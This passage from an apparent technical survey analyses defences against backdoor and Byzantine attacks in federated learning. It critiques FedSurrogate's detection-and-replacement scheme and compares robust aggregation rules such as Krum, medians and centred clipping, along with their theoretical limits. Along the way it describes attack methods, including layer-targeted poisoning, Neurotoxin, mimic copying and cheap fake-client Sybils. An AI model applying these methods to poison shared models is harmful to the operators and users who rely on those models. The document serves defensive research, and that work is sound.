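The server first looks for the layers where an attack is most visible. For each layer $\ell$, it averages the cosine distance between every pair of clients to get a disagreement score, $d_\ell$. Attackers change some layers so that the trigger leads to their chosen label, while honest clients change the same layers in other directions. The server therefore treats the five layers with the highest $d_\ell$ as critical, and chooses them again each round. The network for the two simplest datasets has only four layers, so "five" must there mean either the whole network or a count that treats weights and biases separately.

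Next, the server clusters the clients using only their updates to the critical layers. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups points that lie close together. The largest cluster must contain more than half of the clients. The server provisionally trusts the clients in that cluster and treats the rest as suspects.

A second test then reclassifies clients that were wrongly trusted or wrongly suspected. The server gives each client an alignment score based on a fixed set of layers in the middle and at the end of the network, and averages the score over the rounds so far. A trusted client becomes a suspect if its score is more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile, the usual cut-off for outliers. A suspect becomes trusted again, which Abacha and colleagues call rescue, if its score is no higher than 0.4 and no higher than the median suspect's.

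Each remaining suspect keeps its other layers but gets its critical layers from a donor, which is the trusted or rescued client whose update to those layers is most similar to the suspect's. The server then averages all the models, with weights of 1.0 for trusted clients, 0.7 for rescued clients and 0.3 for the patched models of suspects.

If the server catches all four attackers among 20 clients and trusts the other 16, the total weight is $16 + 4 \times 0.3 = 17.2$, and the patched models make up 7% of it. In the layers outside the critical five, that 7% still comes from the attackers, compared with 20% without a defence. FedSurrogate therefore depends on the backdoor being concentrated in the layers it replaces.

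### False positives and accuracy

Abacha and colleagues tested FedSurrogate with 20 clients, 20% of them malicious, on four image datasets with non-IID data. All clients took part in each of 100 rounds. The tests covered three kinds of backdoor attack. In the first, every attacker used the whole trigger, and in the second, each used only a piece of it. The third, Neurotoxin, puts the backdoor in weights that honest clients rarely change, so later training is less likely to erase it.

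The table compares FedSurrogate with FLAME, which also clusters clients but removes the ones it flags. Accuracy and attack success are percentages averaged over the three attacks, and false-positive rates are ranges.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, FLAME | Accuracy, FedSurrogate | Attack success, FedSurrogate | False positives, FLAME | False positives, FedSurrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
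| MNIST | 99.16 | 98.90 | 99.10 | 0.09 | 31.9–32.0 | 1.1–1.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.05 | 86.79 | 88.78 | 0.16 | 31.4–31.5 | 1.1–1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.05 | 83.30 | 87.65 | 1.77 | 31.9 | 5.2–9.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.75 | 56.75 | 66.68 | 0.24 | 31.9 | 2.3–7.9 |

FedSurrogate caught at least 98.8% of attackers in all of these tests. On CIFAR-10, it wrongly flagged about one of the 16 honest clients each round. FLAME's false-positive rate hardly changes with the dataset or the attack, which suggests that the false positives come from how FLAME forms clusters rather than from how unusual the clients' data is.

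These results are strong, but Abacha and colleagues overstate them slightly when they say that FedSurrogate had the lowest false-positive rate in every test. On CIFAR-100 under the Neurotoxin attack, FedSurrogate caught 98.8% of attackers and wrongly flagged 7.9% of honest clients, while FoolsGold, an older method, caught 99.8% and wrongly flagged 1.0%. FLShield was also slightly better in one test on Fashion-MNIST.

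The method still worked reasonably well with more clients. As the number rose from 20 to 100 on CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate stayed below 2.5%. Accuracy fell from 87.9% to 77.4%, but it fell almost as much under ordinary averaging with no attackers, from 89.2% to 80.0%, because each client had less data.

FedSurrogate was less effective against an attack that targeted particular layers. Malicious clients swap layers between a clean and a backdoored model to find out which ones the backdoor needs, then poison only those. On CIFAR-10, FedSurrogate's false-positive rate rose to 16.4%, its true-positive rate fell to 95.5%, and accuracy fell to 84.7%. The backdoor still worked only 1.1% of the time, so most of the harm came from wrongly flagging honest clients. The same attack had little effect on CIFAR-100. Abacha and colleagues also designed two attacks that imitate honest updates with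 full knowledge of the defence, and neither succeeded more than 2.6% of the time.

The comparison with FLAME is weak evidence about the effect of replacement itself, because FLAME also limits the size of updates and adds noise, which reduces accuracy, and it flags many more honest clients. A fair test would use the same detector in two runs, dropping flagged clients in one and replacing them in the other.

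### Rescuing honest clients matters more than replacing them

The closest to such a test is Abacha and colleagues' ablation, which measures what each component of the method contributes. On CIFAR-10 with the ordinary backdoor attack, every component improved accuracy. Rescue improved it most, by 1.56 percentage points, so replacement must have added less.

The example with one weight shows why. Suppose the server flags the two honest clients that send −4, and then applies FedSurrogate's weights.

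| Treatment of the two rare clients | Resulting average |
|---|---|
| Full weight | 0 |
| Rescued, at a weight of 0.7 | 0.26 |
| Replaced at a weight of 0.3, in a layer outside the critical five | 0.65 |
| Replaced at a weight of 0.3, in a critical layer | 1 |
| Dropped | 1 |

Rescue recovers most of the correct result because it uses the flagged clients' real updates. In the critical layers, replacing those updates with a typical donor's does no better than dropping the clients. Replacement does better in the other layers, but only because the server keeps some of what the flagged clients sent.

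*FedDLAD* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2025) achieved a similar gain from rescue without surrogate clients. It also divides clients into trusted and untrusted groups, then "pardons" the untrusted clients whose updates are most similar to the trusted group's average. The experiments had 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, and half of all clients took part in each round. With non-IID data, pardoning raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 points over three datasets, with the largest gain on CIFAR-10, from 74.4% to 76.2%. Pardoning can also let attackers back in. The backdoor's success rate rose from 1.8% to 3.5% on Fashion-MNIST, though it fell on the other two datasets.

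The choice of donor seems to matter a great deal. When Abacha and colleagues chose donors by Euclidean distance instead of cosine distance, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.92% to 85.86%, a loss of 2.06 points that exceeds the gain from any component in the ablation. If the donor test and the ablation are comparable, copying from a poorly matched donor was worse than not replacing the suspect at all. This fits Wang and Xu's proof, in which the benefit of substitution depends on how well the substitute matches.

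Differences of one or two percentage points may not mean much, though. In the same set-up, ordinary averaging reached an accuracy of 90.25% with four attackers and 89.20% with none. Attackers shouldn't make a model better at its normal task, so the difference may be due to chance, or to the attackers training for longer in each round than the honest clients. Repeating the ablation with different random starts would help show whether replacement has a real effect.

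Ding and colleagues also tried replacing individual numbers within an update. If a client's change to one weight was far outside the range of the other clients' changes, they replaced it with the median. Even on CIFAR-10, where this worked best, the backdoor succeeded more than 40% of the time. Reversing the sign of the outlying change instead reduced the average success rate to 2.4% across four datasets, probably because the reversed change counteracts the attack.

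The reversal could be harmful when the unusual client is honest. In the example, the two updates of −4 would become +4 and point the same way as the other eight. The server could then accept them, which would make the average 1.6, compared with 1 if it had dropped the two clients.

### What the alignment score measures

Because rescue contributes so much, FedSurrogate needs to rescue the right clients, but its published description is contradictory. Abacha and colleagues write that the alignment score is high for honest clients and low for attackers, yet their rule rescues suspects with low scores and demotes trusted clients with exceptionally high ones. If the scores behave as described, the rule would rescue attackers and demote honest clients.

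That is very unlikely, because the method caught nearly all the attackers. Abacha and colleagues also explain that a strong attack makes the median suspect's score high, which only makes sense if attackers score high. So the rule is probably right and the description of the score wrong.

The formula suggests a reason. Before rescaling and averaging over rounds, client $j$'s score is

$$\hat{s}_j = \frac{\langle w_j - w^*,\; g^*\rangle}{\lVert w_j - w^*\rVert\,\lVert g^*\rVert}$$

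where $w_j$ is the client's weights in the chosen layers, $w^*$ is the average of all clients' weights, and $g^*$ is the average update. All clients start the round with the same shared weights, so $w_j - w^*$ equals $g_j - g^*$, the difference between the client's update and the average update. The score is positive if the client has moved further than average in the average direction, and negative if it hasn't moved as far. A client that sends exactly twice the average update scores +1, and one that sends half of it scores −1, even though both agree completely with the average about the direction.

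In Abacha and colleagues' experiments, attackers made five passes over their data in each round, while honest clients made two. More passes usually produce a larger update, so the attackers may have scored high partly because they trained for longer. Using more passes for attackers is common in backdoor research, but a real attacker could make only two. An honest client with an unusually large dataset takes more training steps in each pass and could look like an attacker. Abacha and colleagues report no test in which attackers and honest clients trained for the same length of time.

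The rescue rule also requires a rescued client to score no higher than the median suspect, so the server can rescue only about half the suspects, however many are honest. With four attackers and five honest suspects, it can rescue all five honest ones. With one attacker and six honest suspects, it can rescue at most four, barring ties, and will wrongly replace at least two honest clients. In a round without any attackers, it would still treat nearly half of a large group of suspects as malicious. FedSurrogate's low false-positive rates may therefore depend on having a fair number of attackers.

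Abacha and colleagues also used their knowledge of which clients were malicious to choose the threshold of 0.4. They tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and measured a false-positive rate of 24.7% at 0.1, where the server rescues fewer clients, and 3.7% at 0.4. An operator without that knowledge couldn't tune the threshold this way.

### Donors that passed the same test

FedSurrogate trusts its donors only because they passed the detector that flagged the other clients, so the detector's mistakes can also affect the choice of substitutes.

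The two honest clients with rare data, which both send −4, are one example. Each is the other's best donor, but a detector that flags one will probably flag both. Unless the server rescues the other client, the donor has to be one of the eight typical clients, and replacement then fills the gap with the kind of data that is already most common in training.

A missed attacker is a bigger danger, because attackers with the same backdoor tend to change the critical layers in similar ways, and the server looks for donors with similar critical layers. If it catches three of four attackers, the fourth could easily become the donor for all three. Its critical layers would then have a weight of $1 + 3 \times 0.3 = 1.9$ out of 17.9, or 10.6%. That is almost double the 5.9% (1 out of 17) they would have if the server dropped the three suspects.

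Using other layers to look for donors might be safer, since those layers may reflect the client's data more and the attack less, but the attacker controls them too.

This problem should be rare if the detector works well. With four attackers over 100 rounds, a true-positive rate of 99.8% means less than one miss in total. Under the layer-targeted attack, the rate was 95.5%, which means about 18 misses, and the backdoor still failed. One reason may be that a missed attacker gains extra influence for only one round, and later rounds of honest training can weaken the backdoor.

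The protection fails when too many clients are malicious. Abacha and colleagues increased the malicious share of the 20 clients on CIFAR-10 while keeping everything else the same. The attack success rate was below 2% when up to 35% of clients were malicious, but rose to 15% at 40% and 75% at 45%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 84–85%, so monitoring it would not have revealed the attacks.

The size of the trusted cluster may explain this sudden change. With 20 clients, the cluster must have at least 11 members. At a malicious share of 35%, 13 clients are honest, so two of them can fall outside the cluster without forcing an attacker into it. At 40%, only one can. At 45%, exactly 11 are honest, so if even one has unusual data and falls outside, the cluster must include at least one attacker. The second test might still catch it, but if it doesn't, the attacker can serve as a donor for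 the others. The method therefore needs honest clients to be similar enough to form a cluster, as well as to be in the majority.

Attackers may also try to earn trust. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) warns that malicious clients can change their behaviour or data so that a selection rule favours them. For instance, if the server prefers small updates, an attacker can train a backdoor with a very small learning rate. Reputation systems can reinforce the trust a client has already earned. In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021), clients pass on each other's updates, and those with a reputation of at least 0.5 form a community whose members raise each other's reputations. In the simulations, clients that consistently sent bad updates ended up with low reputations, but a client that behaves well at first could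 have its reputation raised by the community before it attacks.

The operator can avoid this circularity by basing its trust on something else, such as a loss function that the server evaluates itself, as in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025).

### Recruiting new clients

Abacha and colleagues argue that replacing suspects keeps all clients in the average and avoids reducing the effective sample size. Replacement does preserve the number of models in the average, but not the amount of independent information in the replaced layers, because copying can't add data that the remaining clients don't have. Suppose eight of ten equally noisy clients remain, and the server fills the gaps by copying two of them at full weight. The new average is about as noisy as an average over $10^2/(6 \times 1^2 + 2 \times 2^2) \approx 7.1$ independent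 clients. Dropping the suspects would give an average over eight, and recruiting two new clients would give an average over ten. FedSurrogate's weight of 0.3 makes this loss very small. With 16 honest clients and four different donors, the effective number is 15.8 instead of 16.

Recruiting new clients is in principle the more promising form of replacement, but it is much less developed as a defence. RCSR explicitly replaces clients, but its purpose is reliability. Some other systems bring in different clients as a side effect of how they select participants. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) lowers the reputation of every client that took part in a bad round and makes clients with low reputations less likely to be selected, so others get their places. Honest clients recover their reputations in later rounds, while attackers keep losing theirs because they continue to take part in bad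 rounds. The method doesn't look for newcomers with similar data, so it may replace a client that has rare data with a typical one.

Spare clients are also common in systems that must handle dropouts. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) describes overselection, in which the server picks more candidates than it needs and continues with those that are available. This guards against absence but doesn't make the spare clients trustworthy. The same paper treats corrupted clients as indistinguishable from honest ones.

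An operator that recruits at random from the same population will often recruit more attackers. If 20% of the available clients are malicious, the chance that four new clients are all honest is $0.8^4$, or 41%. On average, four replacements include 0.8 attackers and 3.2 honest clients. This is clearly better than keeping the four original attackers, but dropping them without replacement would leave no attackers. Whether the extra data is worth the extra risk depends on how quickly the server can catch the new attackers.

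Open enrolment makes this worse, because an attacker can create new clients to replace those it has lost. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) estimated the cost of attacking a system with 3,400 clients that limits the size of updates, assuming that a fake client costs $1 and taking over a real one costs $100. Making 5% of the clients malicious cost $179 with fake clients and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Doing the same with real clients cost $17,000 and lowered it by 3.0 points. For $1,458, an attacker could add enough fake clients to make up 30% of the total and lower accuracy by 17 points. At these prices, the attacker loses only about $1 when the system removes a fake client and then recruits from the same open pool.

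The operator can give newcomers less influence until they have proved themselves. *Fast, Private, and Protected* instead starts every client at the maximum reputation of 1, which would help an attacker that returns under a new name. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), newcomers start at 0.5, compared with over 0.85 for clients with a proven record, and a cooldown further limits their influence when participants vote on whether to accept a new model. Giving newcomers' updates less weight in the same way would reduce the harm a malicious substitute can do, but also the benefit of an honest one, especially one recruited for its rare data. In split learning, a substitute would also need clean client-side weights to start from, which may mean going back to an earlier version.

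Checking identities can also keep fake clients out. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested a system that does this. The system rejected every fake client, and the model performed as well as it did without an attack. The paper then tested an attack in which the largest approved client flipped its labels, with ordinary averaging and no further defence. The model's AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, was still above 0.87 in two of three runs. In the third it fell to 0.48, compared with 0.83 at round 50 of the same run without the attack.

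## The case for limiting every client's influence without identifying attackers

Removing or replacing attackers requires identifying them correctly. Supporters of robust aggregation argue that this identification is unnecessary as long as no small group of clients can move the combined update far. The server then never has to label an honest client with unusual data as malicious, and an undetected attacker can do only limited harm.

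Ordinary averaging offers no such protection. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single attacker can set any weighted average to whatever value it likes. If the server computes $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ from the clients' updates $V_i$, and attacker $n$ wants the result to be $U$, it sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n}\lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

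The server could cancel this by setting $\lambda_n$ to zero, but Blanchard and colleagues point out that it would first have to detect the attacker. They instead looked for a way to combine updates that isn't a weighted average.

### Krum, the coordinate-wise median and centred clipping

Their rule, Krum, uses one client's update and discards the rest. If up to $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, the server gives client $i$ the score

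$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other clients whose updates are closest to $V_i$. It then picks the update with the lowest score. Leaving out the most distant clients is essential. If the score included everyone, one attacker could send an extreme update that drags the average far away, and a second could send exactly that average, which always has the smallest total squared distance to all the updates.

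Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum works if $2f+2<n$ and the honest updates are IID and not too noisy. The server also needs a value for $f$, and overestimating it raises the lowest error training can reach, according to *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025). Many people prefer MultiKrum, a variant that averages several low-scoring updates, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues published *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

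The coordinate-wise median is simpler. For each weight in the model, the server takes the median of the clients' values.

Centred clipping keeps every client's update but limits its size. The server starts from a guess $v$ at the average, such as the previous round's result, and computes

$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (V_i - v)\,\min\!\Big(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert V_i - v\rVert}\Big)$$

so no client can pull the result more than $\tau/n$ away from $v$. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi introduced this rule in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020).

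Suppose ten clients train a model with a single weight. Eight send an update of 0 and two send something larger.

| Rule | Result if two clients send 5 | Result if two clients send 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1,000 |
| Krum, with $f=2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Centred clipping, with $v=0$ and $\tau=1$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Making the two updates a thousand times larger has no effect on the robust rules.

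These rules work best when all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives error rates for the median and the trimmed mean in that setting. With the trimmed mean, attackers add an error of order $\alpha/\sqrt{N}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\alpha$ is the malicious share and $N$ is the number of examples per client. Quadrupling each client's data therefore halves this error. With non-IID data, some of the error attackers cause remains however much data the clients have.

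### Why the updates may not reveal who is malicious

The correct result in the table depends on which clients are honest. If all ten are honest and two of them send 5, the correct result is the average, 1. If those two are malicious, it is 0. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same output $x$. The errors, $|x-1|$ and $|x|$, add up to at least 1, so the output is wrong by at least 0.5 in at least one case. Choosing $x$ at random doesn't help, because the expected errors also add up to at least 1.

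A detector that removes the two clients outputs 0, which is wrong by 1 if they are honest, while averaging is wrong by 1 if they are malicious. The safest output is 0.5, which limits the two clients' influence without removing it.

Knowing the exact number of attackers would distinguish these two cases, since one has none and the other has two, but it isn't always enough. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) gives a construction in which it doesn't help. Suppose exactly two of ten clients are malicious, eight clients send 0, one sends −8 and one sends 8. If the attackers are the client that sends 8 and one that sends 0, the honest average is −1. If they are the client that sends −8 and one that sends 0, it is 1. Any output is wrong by at least 1 in one of these cases. The same holds if every client reports the complete probability distribution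 behind its data, because an attacker can choose a plausible distribution and imitate it perfectly. Collecting more data or watching for more rounds wouldn't help either.

The size of the unavoidable error depends on how much honest clients can differ. If an honest client could send 5,000, the error in the first example could be 500 instead of 0.5. Any guarantee therefore needs a limit on honest variation. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, assume that for every setting $x$ of the weights

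$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{G}} \lVert \nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f(x) \rVert^2 \le \zeta^2$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of honest clients, $f_i$ is client $i$'s loss and $f$ is the honest clients' average loss. They prove that for any training algorithm there are $n$ clients, at least $(1-\delta)n$ of them honest, that satisfy this limit and for which the algorithm's output $\hat{x}$ has an expected error of at least

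$$\mathbb{E}[f(\hat{x})] - f^\star \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{\mu}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla f(\hat{x})\rVert^2 \ge \Omega(\delta\zeta^2)$$

Here $f^\star$ is the lowest possible loss, $\mu$ measures how strongly the honest losses curve upwards, and $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times".

The first ten-client example is a case of their proof. Give eight clients the loss $x^2/2$, which is lowest at 0, and two clients the loss $x^2/2 - 5x$, which is lowest at 5. Then $\delta = 0.2$, $\zeta^2 = 5$ and $\mu = 1$. The proof gives a squared gradient of at least $\delta\zeta^2/4 = 0.25$, which is the square of the 0.5 found above. (For the loss, the paper's constant of 1/4 should be 1/8, but this doesn't affect the order of the bound.)

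The algorithm in this theorem has access to every client's entire loss function, which is far more than a real server receives, so no detector that works only from what clients send can beat the bound in the worst case. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) therefore starts from the premise that malicious clients can't be distinguished from honest clients whose losses are outliers.

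An attacker that sends random numbers is easy to catch. The theorem covers only an attacker that behaves exactly as some honest client with unusual data would, which also limits the harm it can do. Karimireddy and colleagues show that suitable robust rules keep the squared gradient within a constant multiple of $\delta\zeta^2$, plus terms that shrink as training continues. This is probably the best argument for limiting influence, because it means that in the worst case limiting influence does about as well as any method that tries to identify attackers, without the risk of accusing an honest client.

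The guarantee covers only the average loss on honest clients' data, and that loss can be very low even if the model has a backdoor. Karimireddy and colleagues leave backdoors out of their analysis and call them an open problem.

### Attackers that copy an honest client

Karimireddy and colleagues also designed an attack, called mimic, that exploits the variation among honest updates. All the attackers send exact copies of one honest client's update. Because an honest client really did send that update, the researchers argue that no filter can tell the copies from the original. To choose which client to copy, the attackers watch the honest updates for about one pass over the data, find the direction in which these vary most, and pick the client that is most extreme in that direction.

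They tested the attack on handwritten digits with 20 honest clients and five attackers. In the non-IID version, they sorted the pictures by label before dividing them, so each honest client had pictures of roughly one digit. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with and without a remedy called bucketing. Besides the rules above, it includes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The last two columns are for a separate test without attackers, in which each digit had about half as many pictures as the one before.

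| Rule | Mimic, IID | Mimic, non-IID | Mimic, non-IID, with bucketing | No attack, imbalanced non-IID | No attack, imbalanced non-IID, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 93.2 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 98.8 | 98.7 |
| Krum | 90.4 | 37.3 | 53.2 | 89.9 | 93.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8 | 64.3 | 78.6 | 80.4 | 95.6 |
| Geometric median | 92.9 | 78.9 | 91.2 | 82.6 | 97.3 |
| Centred clipping | 93.2 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

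With non-IID data, the mimic attack, in which attackers copy one honest client's update, reduced Krum's accuracy to 37%, while accuracy under plain averaging stayed at 93%. Under averaging, the copied client's share of the result rises from 5% to 24%, which distorts the model but leaves the other clients with most of the influence. Krum uses only the update with the closest neighbours each round, which favours six identical updates. Plain averaging is still unsafe, because an attacker can ruin the average by sending a huge update.

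The test without attackers is more worrying. The two most common digits made up about three quarters of the pictures and the three most common nearly 90%, so the 80% accuracy of the model trained with the median means it had learned little about most of the digits. Krum and the medians are designed to pick a typical update, but no client is typical when every client has different data. If about half the clients send +1 and the rest send −1, the average is close to 0, but with an odd number of clients these rules must return +1 or −1.

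Robust aggregation can therefore exclude honest clients, much as a detector does when it wrongly flags them. A median may leave out the updates from a consortium's only children's hospital in every round without the hospital ever being flagged. In one way this is worse than a wrong flag, because the operator has nothing to review.

Krum can also pick the attackers. In another of Karimireddy and colleagues' non-IID tests, a few of the 20 clients flipped their labels, and Krum selected those clients almost every time. This is probably because the attackers had pictures of all ten digits, so their updates were closer to the middle than those of honest clients, who had only one or two digits.

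### Bucketing and its cost

Bucketing makes the updates more alike before the server applies a robust rule such as Krum or the median. The server shuffles the clients, divides them into groups of $s$, averages the updates in each group, and applies the rule to these averages. For example, if $s = 2$ and half the clients send +1 while half send −1, about half of the pairs average 0, a quarter average +1 and a quarter average −1. The median of these averages is then very likely to be 0, the mean of all the updates.

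Karimireddy and colleagues prove that buckets of $s$ clients reduce the expected squared distance between honest inputs by a factor of $s$. But one attacker can spoil a whole bucket, so the malicious share of inputs can grow by up to a factor of $s$. With 25 clients and five attackers, buckets of two give 13 inputs, of which attackers can spoil five, or 38%. Buckets of three give nine inputs, and five spoiled inputs are a majority. The server must therefore choose a bucket size that suits the number of attackers it expects.

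Bucketing helped all the robust rules in the table, but Krum's accuracy under the mimic attack was still only 53%. The theorem doesn't cover that result because it requires fewer than a quarter of Krum's inputs to be malicious. A fifth of the clients were malicious, and buckets of two can double that share among the inputs.

Centred clipping did well even without bucketing, perhaps because it never completely discards an honest client's update. Karimireddy and colleagues strongly recommend it for practical use. However, its proof holds only when at most 10% of clients are malicious, and the right clipping limit $\tau$ depends on how much honest clients differ, which the server doesn't know. They used a simple formula for $\tau$ that worked in their tests, but describe setting it automatically as an open question.

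### When an honest majority isn't enough

A fixed limit $\zeta^2$ on honest variation is often unrealistic. Even in simple regression, the differences between honest clients' gradients can grow without limit as the model moves away from a good solution. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore use a more flexible condition:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}} \lVert\nabla L_i(\theta) - \nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)\rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\lVert\nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)\rVert^2$$

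Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of honest clients, $L_i$ is the loss of client $i$, and $L_{\mathcal{H}}$ is the average loss over honest clients. $G$ limits how much honest clients' gradients differ at the best shared model, where the average gradient is zero. $B$ limits how quickly these differences grow away from that model. Setting $B=0$ gives the earlier condition, with $G$ in place of $\zeta$.

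Allouah and colleagues prove that, over the class of losses satisfying this condition with $G>0$, an algorithm can guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with $f$ attackers among $n$ clients only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$$

The first limit is the breakdown point. Once the share of malicious clients reaches it, the error can be arbitrarily large. The second fraction in the error bound grows rapidly just below that point, as the last two columns show.

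| $B$ | Breakdown point | Value of $f/(n-(2+B^2)f)$ with 10% malicious | With 15% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

With $B=2$, an operator with 100 clients can tolerate at most 16 attackers, even though 84 clients are honest.

The proof shows why an honest majority may not be enough. Updates from the first $f$ clients pull the weights toward some point $z$, and updates from the last $f$ pull them toward zero. The clients in the middle also pull toward zero, but only very weakly. If their pull is weak enough, the best model for the honest clients is near $z$ when the last group is malicious and at zero when the first group is. The server can't tell which group is malicious, so it can't choose between the two models. A phone network could have a similar problem with photographs of kangaroos. Most phones have none, so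 their updates have little bearing on how the model should classify kangaroos. If ten honest phones have such photographs and ten malicious phones claim to have them with different labels, only half of the phones that matter for classifying kangaroos are honest.

Allouah and colleagues trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of only one digit, and between one and nine attackers that reversed the sign of their gradients. They tested Krum, two kinds of median and the trimmed mean, after mixing every update with its nearest neighbours. All four rules failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. A breakdown point of one quarter would correspond to $B^2=2$, but none of these rules is known to tolerate as many attackers as the theory allows, so a better rule might have tolerated more.

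### What changes during training

The unavoidable error in the lower bounds disappears if one model can fit every honest client's data perfectly, because every honest gradient is then zero at the best model and $G=0$. This is plausible for neural networks with many more weights than they need. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that robust aggregation can then reach the best model if the malicious share is small enough. Honest clients agree more as training goes on, so attackers find it harder to interfere without standing out. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) criticises the usual fixed limit on variation for failing to capture this harmless kind of difference between clients.

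Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, note that detection also benefits when $G=0$, because attackers that deviate are easy to identify as outliers and exclude. The two approaches therefore differ mainly in how they treat clients whose data a shared model can't fully reconcile, such as two hospitals that label the same kind of scan differently, where a larger network can't determine which label is right.

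Most of this work assumes $G$ and $B$, so it is hard to say what they would be in a real system. In *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) derive them for regression problems in which each client draws $\tau$ new examples every round. They find that $B^2$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\tau$, so using four times as many examples would roughly halve $B$. Reducing $B$ from 2 to 1 raises the breakdown point from 1/6 to 1/3. With enough examples per round, their guarantee holds for any malicious share below one half.

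Only the part of $G$ that comes from noise shrinks with more data. The rest is the average squared difference between honest clients' true models, which more data can't reduce. In the first ten-client example, two clients whose true value is 5 will keep sending 5 however many examples they have.

This result doesn't contradict Allouah and colleagues' breakdown point, because it assumes more about the clients. The worst case behind that breakdown point requires some clients' losses to depend much more strongly than others' on a given weight. Toso and colleagues assume that all clients' inputs have the same basic statistics, which largely rules this out once each client has enough examples. That assumption would fail if, for example, some clients photographed cars in snow and others in sunshine. The result also requires new examples, so it wouldn't apply to a hospital that trains repeatedly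 on the same archive.

### Sharing only part of the model

Another way to reduce harmful variation is to let clients' models differ. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), every client keeps its own final layer, called a head, and shares only the layers before it. In each round, clients fit their heads to their own data and send updates for the shared layers, and the server combines these updates with a robust rule. Two hospitals that label scans differently can then use the same features of a scan while keeping their own labels.

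The permanent error caused by differences between honest clients provably disappears, and the remaining error shrinks with more rounds or more data. The proof assumes that the same shared layers, with a suitable head, could fit each client's data up to random noise. It also requires the share of malicious clients to be small enough and training to start close to the right answer.

Each round of the experiments included 50 honest clients and five attackers. Updates were combined using a version of Krum that first mixes neighbouring updates. Under the mimic attack, personal heads raised accuracy from 46.4% to 88.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.3% to 92.4% on FEMNIST.

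The CIFAR-10 gain probably overstates the protection against attackers. Each client had pictures from only two of the ten classes, and the test measured accuracy on each client's local data. If the local test pictures came from the same two classes, a personal head only had to choose between two answers and could be right half the time by guessing, while the shared model had to choose among ten. The FEMNIST result is more convincing because each client has a different person's handwriting, and most clients have many of the same characters.

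With this method, participants also can't download a finished model. Each hospital has to fit its own model head, which requires labelled data.

### Can other evidence break the tie?

Supporters of detection can reply that a server often has more information than one round of anonymous updates. It may have a history of each client's behaviour, some knowledge of how honest updates should be related, or evidence from outside the training process.

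Using clients' past updates helps against attackers that hide in random noise. An honest client computes each gradient from a small batch, so its updates vary from round to round. This variation can hide a small, steady push like the drift in Younesi and colleagues' attack. Karimireddy and colleagues proved in *Learning from History* that a rule with no memory keeps an error of order $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$ against such attacks, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This result applies to Krum and the median, even with IID data.

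In their solution, each client sends a running average of its gradients, $m_i \leftarrow \beta m_i + (1-\beta) g_i$, known as momentum. With $\beta = 0.9$, independent noise shrinks to about 23% of its size, while a constant push keeps its full strength and becomes easier to see or limit. Like a ban, this requires clients to keep the same identities, and the same clients must remain malicious throughout. If different clients can be malicious in each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. The paper suggests registering participants in advance and calls permanently removing suspects "a decision of high risk".

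Momentum averages out a client's noise but not the lasting differences between clients. In the first ten-client example, the two clients that send 5 have a running average of 5, whether they are honest or malicious. The heterogeneity bound assumes that the algorithm has each client's full loss function, so a client's history can't, in general, show which clients are honest. A long history can still expose attackers that behave inconsistently, and FLDetector looks for this inconsistency.

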